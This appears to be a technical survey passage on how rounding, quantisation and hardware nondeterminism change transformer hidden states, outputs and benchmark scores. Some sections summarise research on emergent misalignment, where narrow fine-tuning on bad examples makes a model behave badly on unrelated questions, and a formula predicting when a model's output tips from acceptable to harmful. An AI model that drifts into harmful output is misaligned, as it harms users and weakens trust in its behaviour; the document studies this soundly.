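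The researchers simulated rounding in 40-layer transformers with random weights, 20 coordinates and 20 tokens. Across 5,000 random draws, the mean relative error grew almost exponentially with depth, as the theorem suggests. The median was orders of magnitude lower, so most networks had small errors and a few had enormous ones. Multiplying the key-query product by $\lambda$ raised the error roughly in proportion to $\lambda$ in 10-layer transformers and to $\lambda^2$ in 20-layer ones. The bound allows increases of up to $\lambda^{10}$ and $\lambda^{20}$, respectively.

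The choice of measure probably explains part of the gap between mean and median. The coordinatewise error is the largest relative error among 400 coordinates, so a coordinate near zero makes a harmless error look huge. For example, an error of 0.001 in a coordinate of size 0.0001 counts as 1,000 per cent.

The same caution applies to the finding that RMSNorm is more stable than LayerNorm. RMSNorm at most doubles the relative error of a coordinate. LayerNorm can enlarge it without limit when the coordinate is close to the mean, because subtracting the mean leaves almost nothing. If we measure errors by the length of the whole vector, the amplification factor is 1 for RMSNorm and $\|x\|/\|x-\mu\|$ for LayerNorm. The LayerNorm factor is close to 1 if the mean is small, but about 100 if every coordinate is 100 plus a variation of size 1. LayerNorm is therefore unstable mainly when hidden states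 have a large common offset.

In the follow-up paper *LAMP*, Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues (2026) looked for the operations where rounding does the most harm, instead of trying to control the total error. They simulated GPT-2 XL with key-query products added up in BF16, then recomputed 0.9 per cent of the products in 32 bits, choosing the ones whose errors softmax would amplify most. This brought the model's predictions as close to those of the 32-bit version as three extra bits in every product would have. Recomputing the same number of randomly chosen products had no effect. The harmful errors were therefore concentrated in very few products, as one would expect if these errors matter only where attention is divided between different tokens.

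### Predicting where rounding does damage

In *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, Baek (2025) derives a bound for rounding with the same product structure as the earlier bound for weight errors. New errors are proportional to the precision of the arithmetic, and the layer factor is $1 + \rho$, where $\rho$ is the largest singular value of the module's Jacobian. Baek acknowledges that this factor is approximate for relative errors and that the rigorous factor is $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the approximate factor allows errors to grow about 430,000-fold over 32 layers, while the rigorous factor allows growth of about $2 \times 10^{15}$-fold.

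The theory also requires $\rho < 1$, which trained language models probably violate. Fernando and Guitchounts found layers in Llama whose largest singular value is about a million times the smallest. If both modules in such a layer met the condition, at least one would have a $\rho$ between 0.998 and 1, where the rigorous factor is about 1,000 or more.

Baek tested the theory on Tiny-ViT, a small vision transformer, during short training runs on the image dataset CIFAR-10. The predictor combines the sensitivity of softmax, the scale of the scores and the conditioning of the value vectors with terms for the other modules. Its correlation with the measured rounding error was $-0.26$, but rose to 0.98 after Baek multiplied the predictor by the precision of the number format. BF16 is eight times coarser than FP16, so much of that correlation may just reflect the difference between the two formats.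 Baek reports that the predictor also separates high from low risk within one format, but the published correlations pool the formats.

In all five FP16 runs, peaks in softmax sensitivity forecast peaks in the rounding error 16 to 24 training steps ahead, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.82. Baek also tried to reduce the damage by raising the small constant in LayerNorm's denominator. Baek describes the benefit as small but consistent, yet the average loss improved in only three of six settings and got worse in the other three. In every setting, the standard deviation was larger than the average change.

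### Errors that vanish or jump

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied rounding in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They changed the input embeddings by tiny amounts in 32-bit arithmetic and recorded the final hidden state. On one prompt, changes smaller than about $10^{-10}$ usually left the output identical to the last bit, but slightly larger ones changed it abruptly.

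The cause is in the early layers. A change too small to alter any rounded number disappears. If it alters a single digit, the difference becomes as large as an ordinary rounding error, and the next layers spread it to other coordinates, after which its original direction hardly matters. Much larger input changes, of around 0.1, behave as the Jacobian predicts, growing most along the most sensitive directions. The pattern was the same in BF16 and 64-bit arithmetic, but the thresholds differed.

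Islam and colleagues call the middle regime chaotic. They moved the input in tiny steps and divided each change in the output by the step size. The median ratio was zero, while the means ranged from 260,000 to 8.8 million.

These ratios are large mainly because the steps are so small, so they do not show that the model amplifies real differences a million-fold. A rounding jump of 0.0001 divided by a step of $10^{-10}$ gives a million, even if the exact function is smooth. Over a whole sweep, the final hidden state moved by less than 0.0004 in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, and by 0.015 in the fourth.

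The paper's averaging experiment supports this interpretation. For one prompt, the largest singular value of the Jacobian from embedding to final state was 615. A single measurement in the corresponding direction gave more than 900. Averaging 100 slightly disturbed runs brought the estimate down to about 600, revealing a smooth response that rounding noise had hidden.

A factor of 615 is still large, although the factor for the fiftieth most sensitive direction was only 31. Both factors also measure absolute rather than relative change, and embeddings and final states can have very different lengths. Islam and colleagues did not change any weights. Quantisation errors are many orders of magnitude larger than the thresholds below which input changes are lost to rounding, so the Jacobian is probably a better guide to their effect.

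### Moving the weights to a grid

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, describe a common way to quantise a model. Engineers divide the weights into groups of 128 and give each group its own grid of $2^b$ equally spaced values, where $b$ is the number of bits. The step between neighbouring values is

$$s = \frac{\max - \min}{2^b - 1},$$

and each weight moves to a grid value, so simple rounding causes an error of at most $s/2$.

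If the weights are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest and smallest of 128 are typically about $5.2\sigma$ apart. If the errors are spread evenly between $-s/2$ and $s/2$, their root mean square is $s/\sqrt{12}$.

| Bits | Grid values | Step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | $0.020\sigma$ | 0.6% |
| 4 | 16 | $0.35\sigma$ | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | $0.74\sigma$ | 21% |

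For a typical input, independent random errors of 10 per cent in the weights change a matrix's output by about 10 per cent. The earlier examples used a much smaller error, $\varepsilon = 0.001$. With $L = M = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the Grönwall bound for points on the sphere stops being informative at a depth of 3.

One unusually large weight makes the grid coarser for its whole group. If a group contains a weight of $10\sigma$, the group's range grows to about $12.6\sigma$, and the typical 4-bit error of the other 127 weights rises from 10 to 24 per cent of $\sigma$. Rounding hardly changes the large weight, because it sits at the end of the grid.

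### What quantisation does to scores

Despite errors of this size, 4-bit models usually work well. Liu and colleagues quantised models that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the models' average score on five mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. GPTQ chooses the rounded weights so that each layer's output on sample text stays close to the original. AWQ rescales weights to reduce rounding error in those that multiply large activations.

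| Model | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit GPTQ | 3-bit AWQ | 3-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −1.4 | −2.1 | −16.6 | −10.7 |
| Qwen 7B | −1.1 | +0.6 | −6.8 | −4.5 |
| Qwen 14B | −1.9 | −1.6 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| Qwen 32B | −0.8 | −1.8 | −3.2 | −4.8 |

The drop comes mainly between 4 and 3 bits and is steepest for the smallest model. With 8 bits for the weights, the activations and the stored keys and values, the best method lost less than one point on every model. With 4 bits for all three, the best method lost 2.3 points on the 32B model and more than 10 on the two smallest.

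Small models lose most of their advantage over guessing when their weights are quantised below 3 bits. In *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026), a MobileLLM model with one billion parameters averages 61.2 per cent on eight multiple-choice tasks at 4 bits, 55.5 at 3 bits and 41.6 at 2 bits. Guessing would score about 35. At 2 bits, a model with one eighth as many parameters scores almost as high, at 40.1.

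Bit width alone does not determine how much accuracy a model loses when it is quantised. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 95.3 per cent to 92.1 at 4 bits, but to 65.1 at 8 bits. Another 70B model fell from 94.8 to 11.2 at 8 bits. The weight error should be about 17 times smaller at 8 bits than at 4, so the large losses at 8 bits must have another cause, such as the way the scheme treats activations or a software fault. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found losses of 1 to 4 per cent in most cases at both bit widths, but a loss of 17 per cent for an 8-bit model on one task.

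Larger weight errors can do less damage than smaller ones if they lie in directions that affect the model's output less. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) compared GPTQ with plain rounding to the nearest grid value. On a given grid, plain rounding minimises each weight's error, so GPTQ's weight errors cannot be smaller. Yet on 4-bit Qwen3-4B, plain rounding lowered the average reasoning score from 72.5 to 61.2, while GPTQ lowered it only to 71.6. On the larger Qwen3-30B, both methods preserved the score. Each benchmark had at most 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be chance, but the gap between the methods on Qwen3-4B is much larger.

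### Hard problems and long outputs

Quantisation reduces accuracy more on reasoning tasks than on general ones. Quantised to 3 bits with AWQ, Qwen3-4B lost 26.8 points on Lian and colleagues' reasoning benchmarks but only 3.3 on general benchmarks. Within mathematics, Liu and colleagues found larger losses on harder problems. With 4 bits for weights, activations and stored keys and values, the 32B model lost 4.2 points on competition problems, 1.4 on a mixed set and nothing on primary-school problems.

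One explanation, suggested by Lian and colleagues, is that errors build up over long answers. The original Qwen3-4B writes about 21,000 tokens per competition problem and 1,100 per school problem. But harder problems also leave less room for mistakes of any kind, and length does not explain every result. The 3-bit model lost 51 points on a programming benchmark where the original writes 4,700 tokens, but only 26 on a science benchmark where the original writes 7,800.

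Experiments on stored keys and values also provide evidence against steady accumulation of error. As a model writes, it caches the keys and values of all previous tokens, so errors in the cache affect every later token. Liu and colleagues stored this cache in 4 bits, and the 14B and 32B models lost less than one point on competition problems, even though their answers were often more than 10,000 tokens long. At the same bit width, the QuaRot method cut the 7B model's average score from 63.3 to 6.3, while a simplified version of KVQuant cut it only to 61.6. The difference came from huge outliers in the biases used to compute the model's keys and values. The simplified KVQuant rounds the keys and values before adding these biases, which QuaRot cannot do.

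Quantisation can also change how much a model writes without changing its score. Lian and colleagues found that most 4-bit methods made Qwen3-4B's reasoning 5 to 12 per cent longer on average. AWQ at 3 bits made it almost four times as long, and on one programming benchmark it grew from 4,700 to nearly 50,000 tokens. The extra text often repeated earlier steps. Liu and colleagues saw no clear lengthening at 4 bits but agree that it appears under more aggressive quantisation.

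### "Small" depends on the norm

The table compares three changes to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns whose entries are random with standard deviation 1. The first rounds the matrix to 4 bits, the second deletes one weight of size 10, and the third adds 0.01 or $-0.01$ to each entry in a rank-one pattern, so the change responds to only one input direction. For each change, the table lists the largest entry, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the largest factor by which the change stretches a vector.

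| Change | Largest entry | Root of sum of squares | Largest stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | 0.3 | 410 | 13 |
| Deleting one weight of size 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rank-one pattern | 0.01 | 41 | 41 |

A different change is largest under each norm. The rank-one pattern changes no weight by more than 0.01, and the sum of its squared weight changes is a hundredth of the sum for rounding. But given the right input, it changes the output the most.

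The original matrix turns a typical input of length 1 into an output of length about 64. Rounding moves that output by about 6.4, or 10 per cent, for almost any input. The rank-one change moves the output by 41, or 64 per cent, if the input points exactly in the direction of the change, but by only about 1 per cent if the input is random. In a test on random inputs, the rank-one change would look about a tenth as harmful as rounding.

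### Single influential weights

In real models, a few weights matter far more than most. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that multiplying one RMSNorm scale factor in LLaMA-2 13B by four made the model produce nonsense. Multiplying it by ten raised the perplexity to 4,363. Random changes to two other scale factors had no noticeable effect, and neither did changing the factor for the same coordinate in the first layer. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024) describes such a change as slight.

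Changing one scale factor is a small change only in terms of the number of parameters. The factor multiplies one coordinate of every token, so making it four times as large has the same effect as multiplying a whole column of each following matrix by four, which changes thousands of weights together.

Later in 2024, researchers reported "super weights", single entries of ordinary weight matrices whose removal made a model's performance worse by orders of magnitude. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) finds that this does not hold for all language models. Models where it does hold can still tolerate 4-bit rounding, because removing a weight changes it by 100 per cent, while a rounding grid that stretches from the smallest to the largest weight stores the largest almost exactly.

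The same paper tests whether super weights are a good target for fine-tuning. When the researchers trained only the super weights of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, between 100 and 8,192 parameters, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers improved on the baseline. So the position of the trained weights can determine whether fine-tuning helps or ruins the model, even when their number is the same.

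### Fine-tuning as a directed change

Rounding errors have no purpose. Fine-tuning chooses a change because it alters the model's behaviour, so its size says much less about its effect. To compare the two, let $B$ be some measure of behaviour, such as the probability of a certain answer, and let $g$ be its gradient with respect to all $p$ weights. To first order, a weight change of length $r$ changes $B$ by

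$$r\,\|g\| \;\text{ along the gradient}, \qquad \text{about } \frac{r\,\|g\|}{\sqrt p} \;\text{ in a random direction}.$$

For a model with 8 billion weights, $\sqrt p$ is about 89,000, so a random change would have to be about 89,000 times as long to have the same first-order effect. Long before it reached that length, the second-order damage described by Lintilhac and Shaikh's formula would outweigh the first-order effect, and the change would harm the model in general instead of producing the chosen behaviour.

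LoRA, the most common lightweight fine-tuning method, freezes the original matrix and adds the product of two narrow trained matrices, which limits the change to a low rank. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, LoRA worked well with a number of trained parameters equal to only 0.16 per cent of the model's total. Restricting its updates at the positions of super weights made no statistically detectable difference over ten runs. LoRA's effect therefore seems to come from a coordinated change across whole matrices, like the rank-one pattern above.

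Such a change can affect much more than the training task. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studies this with LoRA updates of rank 32. Training on one narrow combination of domain and task takes 20 to 75 minutes on a single GPU, and the broad test uses 960 answers to 240 prompts. To try to reverse the effect, the researchers merge the update into the model and train a second rank-32 update on well-behaved examples.

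For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-32 update has about 262,000 trainable numbers, or 1.6 per cent of the matrix's 16.8 million. It can respond to at most 32 of 4,096 independent input directions. Neither figure determines the norm of the update, which depends on the training. If the squares of the update's entries had the same sum as those of the 4-bit rounding error, and all 32 directions had equal strength, the update's largest stretch would be about 72 in the units of the table above, compared with 13 for rounding.

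Many models still work after quantisation changes their weights by about 10 per cent in a nearly random direction. To test whether emergent misalignment depends on the size or the direction of the weight update, one could replace the trained update with a random one of the same rank and singular values, and ask the model the same 240 questions.

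## From an error in the hidden state to a different text

Tokens are discrete, so most small errors in a model's hidden state don't change which token it picks. A few do, and the two copies of the model then read different text at the next step. In this section, the horizon is the number of generated tokens.

### The margin that protects a token

Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit. The logit of token $v$ is the inner product of the final normalised hidden state with a learned vector $u_v$. An error $\delta$ in that state changes the gap between the logits of tokens $a$ and $b$ by $\langle u_a - u_b, \delta\rangle$. If $u_a$ and $u_b$ are orthogonal unit vectors, an error shorter than 0.35 cannot close a gap of 0.5.

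A simpler rule uses only $\eta$, the largest error in any logit. In the worst case, the top logit falls by $\eta$ and the second-highest rises by $\eta$, so the greedy choice cannot change while the logit margin (the gap between the two highest logits) exceeds $2\eta$.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the choice changes if and only if some other token's logit rises relative to the top token's by more than the original gap between them. The $2\eta$ rule is safe but often too strict, because the largest logit errors rarely fall on the two leading tokens.

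Du and colleagues ran the small model TinyLlama in BF16 and in FP16 on 100 mathematics problems. A typical logit differed by 0.026 between the formats. The texts diverged on 59 problems. The median margin was about 0.00001 where they diverged, compared with 5.9 at matched steps where they agreed. The error in the hidden state was about the same size in both groups, so the margin determined which errors changed the text.

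Coarse number formats make exact ties common. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two logits in that range are either equal or at least 0.125 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) reports a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, a logit gap of 0.125. In another run the two were practically tied and the model produced "have". A change of one BF16 step in a logit was probably enough to change the text.

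When two tokens are nearly tied, which one wins is almost arbitrary. Islam and colleagues took an input for which two tokens had nearly equal logits and tested a grid of points around it, moving the input by at most $10^{-8}$ in two directions. The winning token differed in about 16 per cent of pairs of neighbouring points, and the regions in which one token won broke up into roughly 800 fragments. On ordinary prompts, the average margin between the top two tokens was 0.54 to 0.98.

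### After the first different token

Once the copies pick different tokens, the bounds for weight errors no longer apply, because those bounds assume that both copies have the same prompt. A theorem for changed prompts may still apply, but its initial error is now the distance between two different token vectors, which does not shrink with the weight error. The copies may still reach the same answer through different text, but a bound on hidden states cannot guarantee that.

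Even rare changes add up over a long text. If each token has an independent chance of 0.001 of changing, the chance that 1,000 tokens all stay the same is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

Real changes are not independent, because some texts contain many more near-ties than others. Suppose half of all prompts have no risk of a change and the other half have a risk of 0.002 per token. The average risk is still 0.001 per token, but about 57 per cent of the texts now stay the same.

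When the model samples its tokens at random, the relevant measure is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two copies assign to any set of tokens. If this distance is at most $\delta$ at every step, suitably shared random draws make the copies pick the same token with probability at least $1-\delta$ at each step. The chance that their texts differ anywhere in $T$ tokens is then at most $T\delta$. For $\delta = 0.0001$ and $T = 10{,}000$, this bound is 1, which is uninformative. Multiplying the per-step probabilities of agreement lowers the bound only to 0.63.

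A bound on the logits gives a better result for the distribution of whole texts. At temperature 1, the setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, logit errors of at most $\eta$ give a relative entropy of at most $\eta^2/2$ per token. Relative entropy is another measure of the difference between distributions, and it adds up along a text. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total-variation distance between the two distributions of finished texts by

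$$\frac{\eta}{2}\sqrt{T}.$$

With an error of $\eta = 0.0002$, $\delta \le 0.0001$ per token, and the new bound over 10,000 tokens is 0.01. So the probability that the finished text has any given property, such as a correct answer, differs by at most one percentage point between the copies, even if they write different texts from the same random draws.

This argument avoids diverging contexts because it compares the copies only on identical beginnings, but the logit bound must hold for every beginning. If $\eta$ were 0.026, the bound would be 0.41 after 1,000 tokens. The bound also becomes weaker at lower temperatures, because dividing the logits by a temperature $\tau$ replaces $\eta$ with $\eta/\tau$. Greedy decoding corresponds to temperature zero, where the bound no longer applies.

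### The same weights, a different text

Different hardware adds numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the sums differ slightly. Three experiments show how often this changes the text a model generates with greedy decoding.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor (GPU), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Du and colleagues compared two number formats on the same GPU. Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, kept the GPU and the format fixed and changed only how Qwen3-0.6B processed its tokens, for instance by padding the prompt with empty positions or by using speculative decoding, in which the model checks several guessed tokens in one pass.

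| Source | What changed | Maximum tokens generated | Texts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Kumar R | checking four guessed tokens at once | 128 | 60% |
| Khan and Kumar R | padding the prompt | 128 | 68% |
| Khan and Kumar R | processing four prompts together | 128 | 69% |
| Du and colleagues | BF16 or FP16, TinyLlama | 256 | 59–70% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 12 set-ups in BF16 | 32,768 | over 90% |
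| Yuan and colleagues | 12 set-ups in 32-bit arithmetic | 32,768 | 2.2% |

The figures from Yuan and colleagues are for one reasoning model on 500 mathematics problems. They compare 12 set-ups, so each problem has more chances to produce a different text than it would with two.

Texts usually diverge early. In Khan and Kumar R's experiment, the median position of the first difference was between token 34 and token 62, depending on the change. With speculative decoding, 32 per cent of texts had diverged by token 64 and 60 per cent by token 128. If the risk per token were constant, 32 per cent by token 64 would imply 54 per cent by token 128, so the simple calculation above describes these texts fairly well. If the average rate over the 128 tokens continued, fewer than one text in 1,000 would remain unchanged after 1,000 tokens.

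Khan and Kumar R recorded the margin at 296 first differences, and it was 0.375 or less at every one. About 11 per cent of all positions had margins that small, so a near-tie was necessary for a change but usually did not cause one.

Recomputing near-ties more carefully does not always help, because earlier errors remain in the cache of keys and values. When Khan and Kumar R had the model recompute each close decision one token at a time, 58 of 100 texts still differed from the reference, compared with 61 without recomputation. When they also rebuilt the cache for the generated tokens, none differed, but the model needed about seven passes per token. By contrast, *MarginGate* (2026) found no measurable drift in the cache before the first changed token when only the batch size varied. Checking 15 to 19 per cent of decoding steps restored identical texts in two larger models.

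Du and colleagues also come close to isolating the effect of a weight error. They stored TinyLlama's weights in BF16 or FP16 but did all the arithmetic in 32 bits, so the two versions differed mainly in how their weights had been rounded, by at most about 0.4 per cent per weight. Their texts still differed on 11 to 12 per cent of prompts. With 16-bit arithmetic, the figure was 59 to 70 per cent, so rounding during the computation changed many more texts than rounding the weights did.

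Comparisons across hardware can also mislead if the prompt changes unnoticed. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, noticed that the Llama 3.2 template inserts the current date into the prompt. When a series of runs continued past midnight, the prompts changed, and up to 37.6 per cent of them appeared to diverge because of the hardware. They also removed a real cause of divergence by fixing the order of additions, which made the output of the model's linear layers bit-identical on three generations of GPU.

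### Different wording or a different answer

A changed text often leads to the same result. On mathematics problems, TinyLlama wrote the same tokens in both formats 41 per cent of the time but gave the same final answer 58 per cent of the time. The difference is much larger for code. Qwen2.5-3B produced identical programs for only 26.2 per cent of problems, but the two programs both passed or both failed the tests for 97.6 per cent. This agreement includes different programs that both fail, but the model solves about half of the problems, so shared failures explain only part of the result.

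A model's total score can stay almost the same while many of its answers change between right and wrong. On 100 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B answered 27 correctly in one format and 28 in the other, but 19 problems changed: nine were right only in the first format and ten only in the second. Llama-3.2-3B answered 66 per cent correctly, and only 2 per cent changed. A more capable model may have larger margins at the decisive steps, but two models are too few to establish this.

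Long chains of reasoning vary more. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16, Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, which is fewer than three of the competition's 30 problems. On the larger set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. The length of the model's answers to the same competition problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For two models without long reasoning, the figure was 120 to 210 tokens, but their answers had a much lower length limit.

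Random sampling mostly removes rounding's effect on accuracy. With 64 sampled answers per competition problem, average accuracy varied by 0.2 to 0.9 points across six set-ups in BF16. Chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points with 1,920 answers, so rounding changed individual texts without detectably changing how often the models were right.

### Errors along a chain of reasoning

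Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, model reasoning as a repeated map $h_k = f(h_{k-1}, x)$, where $x$ is the question and $h_k$ the state after step $k$. Let $\gamma$ be the Lipschitz constant of $f$ in the state and $C$ the constant in the question. If the question changes by $\delta$, the state after $K$ steps changes by at most

$$\left(A\gamma^K + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\,(1-\gamma^K)\right)\|\delta\|,$$

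where $A$ is the largest factor by which the first step can enlarge the change. For $\gamma < 1$, the bound tends to $C\|\delta\|/(1-\gamma)$ and never reaches zero, because the model rereads the changed question at every step.

Under Wang and colleagues' assumptions, the bound rises with $K$, although they conclude that longer reasoning reduces the effect of a changed question. The bound rises because the first step starts from a fixed state, so $A$ is at most $C$, which is smaller than $C/(1-\gamma)$. With $A = C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, after one step the bound is 1.5 times the change in the question, and after many steps it approaches 2 times that change.

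In their experiments, answers do vary less between differently worded prompts when the reasoning has more steps. Across the four models tested, answers also vary less the more capable the model is. On mathematics problems, the measure of variation falls from 0.475 for Llama 2, which answers 14 per cent correctly, to 0.097 for Qwen3, which answers 77 per cent correctly. But correct answers to the same question agree with one another, so higher accuracy automatically lowers this measure.

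The model also passes a continuous state from step to step, whereas a model that reasons in text passes tokens. Under greedy decoding, when two tokens tie for the highest score, an arbitrarily small change can determine which one is selected, so this step has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### A model that keeps reading its own output

*Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when one model generates text forever. The simplest version has one attention layer and no position information, so the text so far matters only through the share $P$ of each token in it.

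After $t$ tokens, one more token changes these shares by only about $1/t$. For a while the history is practically frozen, and the next tokens follow a Markov chain, a random process in which each token depends only on the one before. Let $\pi^*(P)$ be the shares that this chain would produce in the long run. The actual shares drift towards them, and as they drift, the chain changes too. In the limit, the shares follow the differential equation

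$$\frac{dP}{ds} = \pi^*(P) - P, \qquad s \approx \ln t.$$

Time in this equation is the logarithm of the text's length, so going from 1,000 tokens to a million takes only 6.9 units. Blumer and colleagues derive a similar equation for the distribution of cached keys and values in models with many layers, feed-forward layers and normalisation.

They prove that every model in this class has a temperature above which the equation contracts. Above that temperature, the cache statistics approach a single limit, whatever the prompt. The distance to the limit shrinks like $t^{-(1-\kappa)}$, where $t$ is the length of the text and $\kappa < 1$ is the contraction factor of the map that replaces $\pi^*$ in the equation for many layers. For $\kappa = 0.5$, the text must become 100 times as long to reduce the distance tenfold.

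As in the earlier contracting loop, a weight error that changes the map by at most $\varepsilon$ moves the limit by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\kappa)$, although the theorem itself does not compare two models. The two copies can produce completely different texts whose long-run statistics are nearly the same.

Below the temperature threshold, a model can have several limits. In an example with two tokens, let $x$ be the difference between their shares. It follows

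$$\frac{dx}{ds} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{a}{\tau}\,x\right) - x,$$

where $a$ depends on the output weights. For $\tau > a$, both tokens end up equally common. For $\tau = a/2$, one of them eventually makes up about 98 per cent of the text, and random choices early on can decide which.

A small weight error could move $a$ across the threshold, but the effect would show only in an extremely long text. With $a/\tau = 0.99$, the text would have to become about $10^{30}$ times as long for a small imbalance to halve.

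In another example with three tokens, each token becomes more likely as the next one in a fixed cycle becomes rarer, as in rock-paper-scissors. If this effect is strong enough, the tokens' shares of the text never settle. For one such strength, each turn around the balance point at first takes about 22 times as much text as the previous turn.

No finite temperature $\tau$ makes all models converge, because multiplying the output vectors of the non-converging three-token model by $\tau$ exactly cancels the division by $\tau$ in softmax.

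Blumer and colleagues do not calculate the threshold for a trained model. In the one-layer version, the limit approaches uniformly random tokens as the temperature rises, so a trained model might converge only at temperatures where its text is useless. The theory also assumes unlimited context and a positive temperature, which excludes greedy decoding.

### A formula for tipping points

In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (*Patterns*, October 2026), Johnson and Huo ask how soon a model's output changes from acceptable to harmful. They replace the whole transformer with a single effective attention head and sort its possible outputs into groups, each represented by one vector. Here $B$ stands for acceptable content, $D$ for undesirable content and $P_i$ for the items in the conversation so far.

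The head forms an attention-weighted average $c$ of everything in the conversation. At low temperature, it produces $B$ if $c\cdot B > c\cdot D$ and $D$ otherwise. Each new $B$ joins the conversation and changes the average. Setting the two products equal and solving for the number of $B$s gives the tipping point

$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (P_i\cdot B - P_i\cdot D)\,e^{P_i\cdot B/T_{\text{eff}}}}{(B\cdot D - B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B/T_{\text{eff}}}},$$

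rounded up to a whole number. $T_{\text{eff}}$ comes from the scaling of the attention scores. If the numerator is negative and the denominator positive, the output is undesirable from the start. If the prompt favours $B$ and $B\cdot D$ is smaller than $B\cdot B$, the output stays acceptable.

The tipping point can be very sensitive to the vectors. If we set $T_{\text{eff}} = 1$ and use the paper's illustrative values, a prompt $(0.4, -0.3)$, $B = (0.8, 0)$ and $D = (0.9, 0.5)$, the output tips after one $B$. If the first coordinate of $D$ is 0.81 instead, the output tips after 14 $B$s, and at 0.79 it never tips. A small weight error that shifted these vectors could therefore move the tipping point a long way.

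Delayed tipping in the formula requires $D$ to be longer than $B$, because $B\cdot D$ cannot exceed $B\cdot B$ when the two vectors have equal length. Johnson and Huo measure the vectors before the last layer, without normalising them. The final normaliser removes differences in length between hidden states, but the output vectors can still differ in length.

According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue*, the formula predicted the right outcome in 18 of 19 cases on seven open models from three makers. In the February preprint, which covers six models and 18 cases, the formula was right in 16 cases. Always predicting immediate tipping would have been right in 13, so the formula's advantage there is three cases.

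The physicists also asked the same questions about vaccines, violence and self-harm in two orders. The answers were all acceptable in one order and all undesirable in the other. The sum in the formula is the same in either order, so the order can matter only through the model's earlier answers or through position effects that the formula leaves out.

In Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield compares the approach to "explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug". He says the formula cannot represent safety training, the tested models (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT) are old and basic, and the evidence is too weak. Johnson replies that these models share the basic design of current systems and some have a billion parameters. The preprint argues that safety training can move $B$ and $D$ apart without removing the competition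 between them, but none of the tests uses a safety-trained model whose internal vectors are available.

*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) partly addresses the objection about a single component by using one effective head in each of 12 layers. It reports good agreement with models of up to 12 billion parameters. Its formulas, however, set the learned maps to the identity, so they contain no query, key or value matrices in which a weight error could occur.

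## What a stability bound guarantees about a deployed model

Suppose someone proves that a weight error of size $\varepsilon$ moves a transformer's hidden states by at most $C\varepsilon$. To conclude that a model with slightly wrong weights is reliable, we need five premises:

1. The system in the theorem is the system in use.
2. The constant $C$ is known, and $C\varepsilon$ is small enough to be useful.
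3. The actual error is of the kind the theorem covers.
4. Hidden states that are close together lead to similar behaviour.
5. The model behaved acceptably before its weights changed.

### The analysed system and its constants

Most theorems about attention dynamics leave out the feed-forward layers, and trained transformers do not closely follow the differential equations in those theorems. Such a theorem may therefore describe a mechanism in a real model without bounding any quantity in that model.

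The product of layer factors avoids this problem because it applies directly to a finite stack with all its parts. But engineers compute it with software, which can be wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz constants, describes a program that certified an image classifier as robust on 98.42 per cent of test images. Researchers still found small image changes within the certified distance that altered the classification.

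Underestimating the constants can invalidate the guarantee. A common algorithm approaches a matrix's largest singular value from below, so stopping it early gives too small a number. If the estimate is 90 per cent of the true value in each of 20 layers, the product of the estimates is 12 per cent of the true product, and the certified distance is about eight times too large. Algorithms that approach the value from above avoid this error.

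Even a correct constant may be too large. For a classifier whose scores have Lipschitz constant $L$, Brau and colleagues give the guarantee

$$\text{safe input change} = \frac{\text{margin between the top two scores}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

In their example, an ordinary image network had a margin of 10.2, but an input change of about 0.07 removed it. A network with $L = 1$ was guaranteed to keep its answer for any input change smaller than 0.24. A large margin therefore doesn't guarantee a stable answer if $L$ is unknown.

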